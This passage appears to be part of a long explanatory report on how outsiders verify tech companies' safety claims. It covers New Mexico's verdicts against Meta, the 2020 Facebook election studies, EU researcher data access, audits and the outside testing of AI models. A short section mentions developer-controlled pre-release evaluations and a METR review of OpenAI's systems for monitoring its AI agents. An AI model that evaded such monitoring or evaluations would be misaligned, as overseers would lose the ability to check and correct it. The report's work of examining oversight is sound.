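To reach the count, jurors had to estimate how many New Mexicans under 18 would not have used Meta's platforms if the company had properly informed them of the risks. Their estimate of 37,500 is about a fifth of the 180,116 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram in an average month between 2018 and 2024. Meta could have faced more than $2 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). That would have required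 over 400,000 violations. The jury agreed that Meta had deceived people but settled on a much lower number.

### What Meta's records showed about its recommendations

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase of the case without a jury. He ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something everyone shares, such as public health. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a fund for treating and preventing the harm.

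Biedscheid gave his reasons in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He cited many internal documents about risks that he found Meta had not adequately disclosed, but he did not go through the executives' statements one by one.

The most serious evidence was about Instagram's recommender system. In June 2019, Meta tested what Instagram showed to users who followed children's accounts. Instagram recommended similar accounts and photographs of teenagers. According to the document describing the test, "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". Groomers are adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. In October 2020, a Meta employee wrote in a chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that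 broke the company's rules.

The 26% is hard to interpret without the equivalent share for ordinary adults, which Biedscheid did not cite. If that share was 25%, Instagram was treating groomers like everyone else. If it was 5%, teenagers made up about five times as large a share of recommendations for groomers as for ordinary adults. The test result is stronger evidence than the 80%, which comes from a chat message and may be no more than one employee's recollection.

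Two witnesses with opposing interests also described the system in similar terms. Mosseri testified that Instagram had become "more sophisticated in using ranking to understand people's interests". Arturo Béjar, the former Meta safety consultant, told the jury that a product so good at connecting people with their interests would also be good at connecting someone interested in little girls with little girls. Their agreement, together with the test, makes a stronger case than Béjar's testimony alone.

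Damon McCoy, an outside researcher whom the court accepted as an expert on platforms' safety systems, testified that people inside Meta considered autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications to be "dark patterns and addictive-like designs". A dark pattern is a design that steers people into doing something they might not otherwise choose. Several witnesses discussed an internal report showing that Meta knew of the problem as early as 2018. In court, McCoy could explain such records publicly, and Meta's lawyers could challenge his interpretation.

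A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Another document, from June 2023, stated that teenagers had "worse integrity experiences than adults" and that engagement had an especially strong influence on what Instagram showed them.

Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that developers choose the goals of recommender systems, and that Meta could give more weight to education, safety or what users say they value. On this evidence, Meta's recommender system performed its task well, but the task Meta had chosen was part of the problem.

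### Why Meta's safety reports did not count as a warning

Biedscheid found that Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which include its prevalence figures, were not enough to inform the public about the risks or to correct what the company had misrepresented.

One reason was that few people would find the reports. Meta's homepage had no direct link to the section of its website containing them, and app users had to go through several menus to reach it. Neither teenagers nor their parents saw a link when opening an account.

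Biedscheid also relied on expert witness Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common they are. That criticism is fair for the proactive rate but not for prevalence. Biedscheid's conclusion still holds, because a teenager in Albuquerque can learn little from a worldwide average about how likely a stranger is to approach them for sex.

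### Junk tips and chatbots

The judgment's most direct evidence about automated detection came from Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's police unit for internet crimes against children. Technology companies send reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, known as CyberTips, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which works with police forces. Talley testified that his officers needed a warrant to read about 75% of Meta's reports because nobody at the company had reviewed them. The share was higher than for any other platform. He also said most of Meta's reports were "junk tips".

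If Talley is right, a rising number of reports is poor evidence that a company is protecting more children. Suppose it sends 1,000 reports one year, 400 of them useful, and 3,000 the next, 450 of them useful. The police would get 50 more useful reports and 1,950 more useless ones. His testimony reflects one unit's experience, and Meta may reasonably prefer sending a useless report to missing a child in danger. Biedscheid ordered Meta to have a person check every report of new child sexual abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending it.

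He also ordered Meta to measure its rate of detecting new abuse material and improve it by at least 5% within five years. New material is harder to detect than copies of known images because a company can't match it against a database. The order is less demanding than it sounds because Meta does the measuring itself, and the order does not define the rate or specify whether 5% means percentage points or a relative increase. If Meta starts at 40%, it might have to reach 45% or only 42%.

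Biedscheid wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers got around its age checks, but "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that the company should have expected misuse. He ordered it to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using them to simulate such conversations with a minor. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified about how users could create these interactions and why they were dangerous. Neither the judgment nor Meta's leaked chatbot rules give a figure for how often such conversations happened.

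### What the judge declined to order

Biedscheid found that the recommendations of Meta's algorithms could draw users into harmful "rabbit holes", but he refused to order Meta to change how the algorithms rank content. He thought such an order would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He did forbid Meta to recommend a child's account to an adult not already connected to the child.

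New Mexico had also asked for an independent child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because the state's proposal was vague about what the monitor would measure and what standard Meta would have to meet. Meta must instead file its own progress reports with the court twice a year, and the state can ask any outside body to review Meta's compliance. The order also requires Meta to keep its data-sharing programmes for researchers open and to let university oversight boards decide who qualifies.

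Meta has more freedom under this arrangement than it would have had under a monitor. But the judge had a point, since a monitor without a defined measure might have led only to more disputed opinions. The requirements apply only in New Mexico, and Meta had no deadline for introducing the new safeguards, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The company said it would appeal.

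### Twenty-six deceptive statements about Facebook

New Mexico's other case, filed in 2021, grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A personality quiz on Facebook had harvested data from about 87 million profiles, and the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used it to target advertisements during the 2016 US election. The state also challenged what Facebook had told the public about moderating content.

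On 25 September 2026, jurors found 26 of 29 public statements willfully deceptive. The statements fell into five categories, according to Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*:

- users' control of their data
- misinformation
- hate speech
- equal enforcement of Facebook's rules
- the investigation Facebook promised after the scandal.

Nine of the 26 were about Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica, and the other 17 fell into four other categories. The jury found violations in all five categories. Hendricks' example is Zuckerberg's 2010 promise that "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone."

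The dispute over equal enforcement centred on "cross-check", a programme that gave a list of politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra review before Facebook acted on their posts. The company had publicly declared that it must take down, without exception, content that broke its rules. Zuckerberg "strenuously disputed" that the list undercut those declarations, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*. But Meta's longtime head of content policy acknowledged that some violating posts stayed up for days during the extra review. According to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*, the executive said this was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing a prominent user's post. That policy may be sensible, but it differs from the one Facebook had described publicly.

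The public first learned the details of cross-check in 2021 from documents Frances Haugen had copied. Press coverage doesn't make clear whether jurors saw her copies, but New Mexico did not need them, because it could demand the originals from Meta and question Zuckerberg about the programme.

The state failed to prove that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about Covid-19, according to the Associated Press report *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026). This probably refers to the three statements the jury did not find deceptive. The jury did not clear everything Facebook had said about harmful content, since it found violations on both hate speech and misinformation. Hendrix's article lists the jury's finding on every statement.

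### How 26 statements became 43.9 million violations

The jury counted each deceptive statement once for every person in its estimated audience. For statements in major news outlets, the estimate was roughly the whole population of New Mexico. For statements in Facebook's newsroom, executives' posts or other company channels, it was the estimated number of Facebook users in the state in 2020.

| Where the statement appeared | Deceptive statements | Violations for each | Total |
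|---|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 |
| Company channels | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 |
| All | 26 | | 43,899,720 |

This total is 585 times the one in the child safety case, but the juries counted different things, so the totals can't be used to compare how dishonest Meta was. The jury in the child safety case estimated how many young people had used the platforms because they did not know the risks. The other jury counted everyone who might have come across a statement, and counted them again for each further statement.

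On 21 October, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the violations justified the maximum penalty of nearly $219.5 billion, then reduced it to $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) puts the reduced penalty at about $570 per violation. At that rate, one deceptive statement costs about $1.2 billion in a major newspaper and about $790 million in Facebook's newsroom.

Mathew found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. Haugen's lawyers had wanted the SEC to make this kind of finding, which connects a public claim with what people inside the company knew. In the clearest example, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

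If the penalty for a false statement grows with the number of people it reaches, a cautious company might publish fewer safety figures. Withholding figures would not fully protect it, since the child safety jury also considered what Meta had left out. Still, legislators who want companies to publish their error rates would do better to require it than to rely on voluntary disclosure.

### Meta's defence

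Facebook's lawyers told the jury that the state's evidence was outdated. One of them, Dane Butswinkas, argued that the company had significantly improved its safeguards since New Mexico sued, and that in five years of gathering evidence the state had identified only two data breaches. The improvements are a good reason not to judge Facebook's current systems by the verdict, but they do little to defend a statement that was false when the company made it.

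*Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Butswinkas also argued that Facebook protects users from 99% of content that violates its standards. If this was the company's proactive rate, it excluded any violating content that Facebook had missed. Butswinkas gave the figure in a closing argument, which is not evidence. A witness who gave it would have had to explain its denominator under cross-examination.

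Meta's free speech defence is more substantial. Its spokesman Alex Burgos argued that the First Amendment gives the company a right to manage its platforms as it thinks best. C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). A platform may well have a right to give politicians special treatment, but it's much less clear that it has a right to tell everyone else that it doesn't. The defence is stronger for vague statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, because a court could punish a company for an opinion about itself.

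Another Meta lawyer, Matthew Nicholson, objected that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. New Mexico's law covers statements that merely tend to deceive, so the state could win without such proof. The objection is a stronger argument against the size of the penalty, which for some statements depends on an assumed audience of 2.1 million people. Meta asked Mathew to limit the penalty to $3.45 billion, while the state wanted $35 billion to $40 billion.

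### The settlement with other states

The federal trial at which Béjar testified in August ended without a verdict. Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory except New Mexico and Florida, agreeing to add stronger child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Schuettler puts the cost at $18 billion and Hendrix at $17 billion.

The settlement will bring changes to far more children than New Mexico's judgment, and probably sooner. But the trial ended before jurors could decide whether Meta had lied to the public or whether they believed Béjar.

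The amount doesn't show whether Meta did anything wrong either. If Meta thought it had a 30% chance of losing $60 billion, paying $18 billion would cost it no more on average than going to trial. It might pay that much even if it believed it was innocent and would probably win.

As part of the deal, most attorneys general also gave up future claims over Cambridge Analytica for about $459 million. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the others of settling for far too little. Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, told Hendrix that New Mexico's verdict suggests he may be right. The $25 billion order makes the deal look even worse by comparison, but the states that settled have a binding agreement, while New Mexico could lose some or all of its award on appeal.

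### Deceptive claims and faulty AI

A statement can be deceptive even if the AI works well. If a company says its classifier catches 99% of terrorist videos when it knows the figure is 90%, it has deceived the public, even though the classifier is fairly good. Conversely, a company with a poor classifier deceives nobody if it admits that the classifier catches only 4% of hate speech.

Under cross-check, a classifier could have correctly flagged a politician's post as hate speech within seconds, and the post could still have stayed up for days while Facebook's staff reviewed it. The company's promise to enforce its rules equally would then have been false because of a management decision, not a classifier error. The jury's findings on equal enforcement therefore do not establish how accurate Facebook's classifiers were.

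The verdicts are better evidence of what Meta's executives knew and how candid they were. A jury found 26 of the company's statements willfully deceptive, which gives parents good reason to ask for proof of the company's next claim. But Facebook made those statements over more than 11 years, some of them while it was using rules and systems it has since replaced.

Civil juries have to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, and they rarely explain their reasons. Both of New Mexico's juries sat in Santa Fe, which CBS News describes as politically progressive. Jurors elsewhere might have been harder to persuade.

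A judge's choice between experts doesn't settle a scientific dispute, even when the judge gives reasons. Biedscheid accepted an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Ward based it on a 2023 state survey and the medical literature, and adjusted for other causes that the survey covered. Meta's experts testified that existing studies do not definitively show that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought they had ignored too much of the evidence, which was a reasonable conclusion for a judge who had to decide. But a survey from a single year can't rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online, and Ward's estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms.

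If an appeal court ruled that the $25 billion penalty was excessive, the jury's findings about the 26 statements would still stand. If it ruled that the First Amendment protected the statements, Meta would owe nothing for them, even if every one was false. No appeal court appears to have ruled on either case by early December 2026. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal against the $25 billion order to take three or four years. If Meta lost after four years, interest at 15% a year would add about $15 billion.

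## Research and audits done with the company's cooperation

New Mexico got Meta's records by suing the company. Researchers can't do that, so most have to ask for data. They have more to ask about now that Meta has agreed, in its settlement with other states, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to establish independently whether such measures work. A researcher could survey a few hundred teenagers about their sleep, but only Meta can compare how long millions of them used Instagram before and after the change.

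### What researchers gain from working with a company

In the best-known example of cooperation, Facebook agreed in 2020 to study the US presidential election with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the papers that followed.

For one paper, the team counted how many of 208 million American adults on Facebook could have seen each political news link, how many did see it, and how many clicked on it or responded. Outsiders can often count the responses to a public post, but they need Facebook's logs to find out how many people saw it and did nothing.

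*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* uses data on all active American adults on both services, which can show differences between users that an average hides. The average user saw relatively little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, because a small group saw most of it.

Above all, a company can let researchers experiment on real users. In the 2020 project, researchers asked a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, and changed the order of posts in other people's feeds.

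### The chronological-feed experiment

Many critics of recommender systems think platforms should show the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of this change.

In August 2020, Facebook and Instagram placed invitations to a study at the top of American adults' feeds. Participants answered a series of surveys and let the researchers study their activity. From 24 September to 23 December, one group saw the newest posts first, while a comparison group kept the usual feed. Because assignment was random, any large difference between the groups should come from the feed.

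| Content people saw on Facebook | Usual feed | Newest-first feed |
|---|---|---|
| From politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From sources on the other political side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Comparison level | More than two-thirds higher |
| Uncivil content | Comparison level | Almost half as much |

People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on both services, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly over the three months.

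The experiment is good evidence that changing the order of posts for a few months did little to Americans' political attitudes during that election, but weaker evidence about recommender systems in general. Attitudes may take years to change, and a heated election campaign is a poor time to test whether a different feed calms them. People in the newest-first group also saw posts by friends who still had the usual feed, so the recommender system could have influenced what those friends shared.

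The volunteers were unusual too. The experiment on reshared posts had 193,880 participants, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Its comparison group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers weighted their results to make the sample more representative, but weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

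Around the election, Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its recommender system, many of them meant to keep false claims of voter fraud from spreading. As a result, the "usual" feed in the experiment differed from Facebook's normal feed for much of the experiment. Guess and colleagues did not report the emergency changes in their paper.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect from a different Facebook dataset, comparing views of more than a thousand news outlets before and after election day. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than at other times.

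Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the newest-first feed. By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could explain about 9 of those 41 percentage points. If the newest-first feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, a usual feed of the same length contained 59. The changes overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy posts by 24% on those days, the ordinary recommender system would have shown about 68 over the whole period, which is still 32% fewer than the newest-first feed.

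This calculation assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the newest-first feed and that the two teams measured untrustworthiness in comparable ways, but neither assumption is certain. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues looked at whether a source had repeatedly posted misinformation. The 24% also comes from a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the news could account for part of it.

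Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the recommender system Facebook was using at the time. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they agreed that readers should not apply the results to other periods, but maintained their overall conclusions. They had also acknowledged in the original paper that a different recommender system might have produced different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but in the abstract they said they had compared the feed with "the default algorithms", and few readers would have guessed that these included dozens of temporary measures.

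Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published the study, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. There is no evidence that Facebook made the changes to improve the study's results, and the election gave it an obvious reason to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could do this, because platforms do not register changes to their recommender systems the way researchers register their plans in advance. A dated list of every ranking change during the experiment would have solved most of the problem.

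### "Independence by permission"

In its announcement, Facebook (2020) promised to register the study plans in advance, publish the results free of charge and share de-identified data. It also invited Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the work and comment publicly. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews.

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for others. In an article discussed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he wrote that the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

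Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023) described the academics as fully independent and unpaid. The academics refused Meta's money, though the company paid for the research. They had the final say on the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, and Meta had no right to approve papers before publication. These protections make it unlikely that Meta could have suppressed an embarrassing result.

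Meta had more control over which results were possible. It could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics test new features of their own. For example, they could compare the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first, but they could not design a third feed to reduce polarisation. The project could therefore show that some simple changes had little effect on attitudes, but not whether a better recommender system was possible.

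The academics also never had the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably would not volunteer anything else. In one case, academics wanted data on who was connected to whom but understood that they couldn't have it. After *Science* accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used that data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

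Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to find large effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse and attractive to leading journals. But it also meant that the first headlines suggested Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies added to evidence that its main features "alone" did not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings, and noted that serious researchers did not consider social media the only cause.

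Cooperation with companies may also influence what a whole field studies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Studies with such ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features, such as recommender systems. Companies may have steered researchers away from those subjects, or researchers with other interests may be more willing to work with companies.

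### The Social Science One dataset

An earlier project shows why access to data is not enough if only the company can check it. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook began sharing data through Social Science One, a programme academics set up in 2018. Researchers received a huge dataset on links people shared and viewed, with statistical noise added to protect privacy.

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, had noticed that the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published in August. The company called the omission a technical error.

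The missing half of users were those who were not politically active, so their absence could bias results. Suppose untrustworthy outlets supply 10% of the news that politically active users see and 2% of the news that everyone else sees. If the two groups are the same size and see equal amounts of news, the true figure is 6%, but a researcher using the incomplete data would report 10%. Such an error would make Facebook look worse, which is one reason to believe it was accidental, but it could still have spoiled years of work.

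Giglietto found the problem only because Facebook had published a second set of figures to compare with the first. The 24% estimate by Bagchi and colleagues relies on the same dataset, which Facebook has not updated since 2022.

### Article 40: from permission to a legal right

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms, so they no longer depend entirely on a company's goodwill. They apply directly to the company for public posts. They need a regulator's approval for data that only the company can see, as *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, explains. Coimisiún na Meán decides most of these requests because Meta, TikTok, X and many other platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

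The process has five steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in the platform's country or to the one at home, which forwards the application.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether the researcher qualifies. The home regulator can only give an opinion.
3. If the answer is yes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
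4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The platform can also seek mediation or appeal.
5. The researcher gets access under agreed conditions, such as working on a secure system. The regulator can end the access if the researcher stops meeting the requirements.

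Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must be able to protect the data, and show that they need all of it for the period they have requested. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections or children, or assess what platforms do about them. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

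A researcher who meets these conditions can request records that outsiders have so far seen mainly through leaks and lawsuits, including moderation data and the results of a company's own experiments. For example, a team could request the labelled samples behind Meta's prevalence figures, relabel them and estimate the action rate for hate speech in each language. Meta could object but would not make the final decision, whereas in 2020 it did so on privacy and legal questions.

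ChatGPT now falls under these rules too. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists it with Reddit and Roblox among services that now have enough EU users to be covered, and *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the EU oddly classified it as a search engine. Researchers may therefore be able to ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT responds unsafely to real people in distress. However, OpenAI could argue that the classification covers only searches. These conversations are also so private that a regulator would have to impose very strict conditions.

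### Few applications and no early successes

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the EU website opened. They wanted to study how paid political content had spread on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's research tool, and for private records such as internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported.

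The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) puts much of the blame on the researchers. For example, they had not justified the data and time periods well enough or shown that they could keep the data secure. They also failed to prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

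Some of these faults were easy to fix, and strict checks make sense when outsiders request private information about millions of people. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40 and still misjudged the process. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, which will be difficult for researchers at small institutions or those with a question about next month's election.

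Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official acknowledged in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that nobody had obtained any data by then. The new right to data access had therefore not helped anyone check a safety claim in its first seven months.

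### What the Commission has done about X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has enforced the simpler right to public data more actively. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists four failures: X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and forbade them to collect public data themselves. X had raised concerns about confidentiality, but it was selling equivalent access for $5,000 a month.

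X has since promised free access, faster decisions and "appropriate volumes of data", without defining "appropriate". It also agreed that its terms would no longer forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data. The national regulators' joint board considered the plan inadequate, partly because of how X proposed to audit it. But the European Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several requirements, and gave X six months to carry it out, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

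Meta and TikTok have not had to pay a fine over researchers' access. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission reached a preliminary view in October 2025 that both companies had made it too hard for researchers to apply for public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. Meta settled other parts of that case on 30 November 2026 with binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

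### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

CrowdTangle, a popular tool that Meta (then Facebook) bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers search posts by public pages and groups and see how many likes, comments and shares each post had received. Meta closed it in August 2024.

CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some respects because it shows comments and view counts, whereas CrowdTangle mostly showed reactions. View counts are valuable because a post with 1,000 angry comments could have reached 5,000 people or 5 million. But researchers have to do much of their analysis inside a secure system, and Meta limits access to those at universities and non-profit organisations. This excludes most newsrooms, so their reporters have lost a tool they could use on the day a false story spread.

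The library is also incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts before elections in the United States and Germany, then searched for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower requirement alone excluded 49.35% of the posts shown to the accounts. Posts could take up to four days to appear in the tools, so Instagram Stories, which last 24 hours, never appeared.

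Even for posts that researchers could find, much of the information was missing. A browser received 236 pieces of information about an Instagram post, but the library provided only 100. The omissions included moderation labels and signs that the platform had demoted a post. On TikTok, about a fifth of the posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the rules, and some had already received millions of views.

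These gaps make the tools especially weak for checking moderation. In the earlier example, a social network has 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40. A researcher who searches a month later can find at most the 960 that remain, and she can't calculate the action rate without the 40 that are missing. If the company then removes another 500, the library will contain less hate speech, but nobody using it will know how many people saw those posts before they were removed.

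Meta has a reasonable privacy argument for leaving out small accounts, whose owners may not expect anyone to study them. The argument is less convincing when Instagram has recommended their posts to strangers, and it does not explain why Meta withholds its own moderation labels.

### What auditors check

An auditor can see records that a company would never give to a university. The accounting firm EY approved Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 after checking them against the company's own stated criteria.

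EY's audit makes it unlikely that Meta invented its prevalence figures or badly miscalculated them. But EY did not have to decide whether prevalence was the right thing to measure. Suppose Ruth's company defines a conversation as fewer than ten messages, then hires an auditor to check its 95% figure. The auditor can repeat the calculation and approve the figure without looking at the long conversations, where the chatbot does much worse.

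The Digital Services Act requires broader audits. Each year, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, explain what they are doing about them, and pay an independent auditor to check whether they are obeying the act. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that even the resulting documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but readers could not tell whether it had missed any, or how many.

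Some auditors challenge a company's reasoning. Pornhub refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found for the second year in a row that Pornhub was failing to protect minors as the law requires.

Other companies may prefer a more lenient auditor. Bekavac and Palmieri write that most audits under the act have checked procedures, and that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first year. X may have had other reasons for the change, but an audit firm that wants to keep its clients will notice it. A regulator could remove the pressure to be lenient by choosing the auditor and billing the platform.

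On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had drawn billions of views in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest the findings, but if the Commission is right, the company was able to report the same danger every year without doing enough about it.

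A better audit would measure results. The auditor could draw its own random sample of views, have independent reviewers label it, and compare the prevalence they find with the company's figure. To check the tools platforms give researchers, Bekavac and Palmieri propose comparing the data a platform provides with what its users see, and their study shows this is possible.

### Testing AI models by agreement

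Outside testing of AI models has mostly depended on similar permission. A tester can try a public chatbot like any other customer, but needs the developer's help to examine a model before release, switch off its safeguards or read its hidden reasoning. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let a US government institute test major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested unreleased models by agreement with developers.

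Early access lets testers find a problem while the developer can still fix it, but the developer can decide which version they see, how long they have and how much they learn about its training. If testers get two weeks with an early version and the company then changes the model, their results may not apply to the version the public uses.

Who controls publication depends on the agreement between the company and the outside testers. METR, a non-profit group that tests what AI agents can do, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its August 2025 report on GPT-5 because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of its other reports. A developer has good reason to remove a security secret or instructions for a dangerous attack, but it could also use its right of approval to remove an embarrassing result. Readers can judge a report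 better if the testers disclose these terms, as METR did, and say whether the company asked for any changes.

In October 2026, METR published a review of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, which outsiders could not have examined without the company's cooperation. Like the academics who studied the 2020 election, METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations. But it needs their permission for the next test, and a developer that disliked a report could refuse.

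Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to fine developers that deny access.

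## Tests done without the company's cooperation

Anyone can open an Instagram account with a stated age of 14 and record what the app shows. Researchers who do this don't need the company's permission, so the company can't limit their questions or delay their results. They have many claims to check. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Lauinger, McCoy and Wisniewski, 2025) analysed 352 press releases and blog posts about youth safety that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024.

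### Three ways to gather evidence from outside

Researchers create test accounts to see how a service treats a given kind of user. To check a company's claim that adults can't message teenagers who don't follow them, a researcher might create an adult account and a teenage one, try every way the app offers to send a message from the first to the second, and record the screen. She would then repeat the test with new accounts in case the first result was a fluke.

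The main bias comes from how the researcher behaves. An account that pauses on violent videos will probably get more of them. *Meta assails former executive at New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyers raised this at the state's child safety trial, asking Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety consultant who had run his own tests of Instagram, why he was "lingering" on "disgusting" videos. Teenagers also linger, out of curiosity or shock, but an outsider can't tell how many do. Running accounts in pairs, one that pauses and one that scrolls past, would show how much pausing changes what an account is shown.

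Researchers can also ask real users to donate data, usually by installing a browser extension that records what the service shows them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech in court, describes how the news organisation The Markup paid Facebook users to browse with a tool of this kind. The Markup found that Facebook was still recommending political groups after it had promised to stop. Donated data shows what real people saw, but the donors may not be typical of all users, and a browser extension does not record what they see in the phone app.

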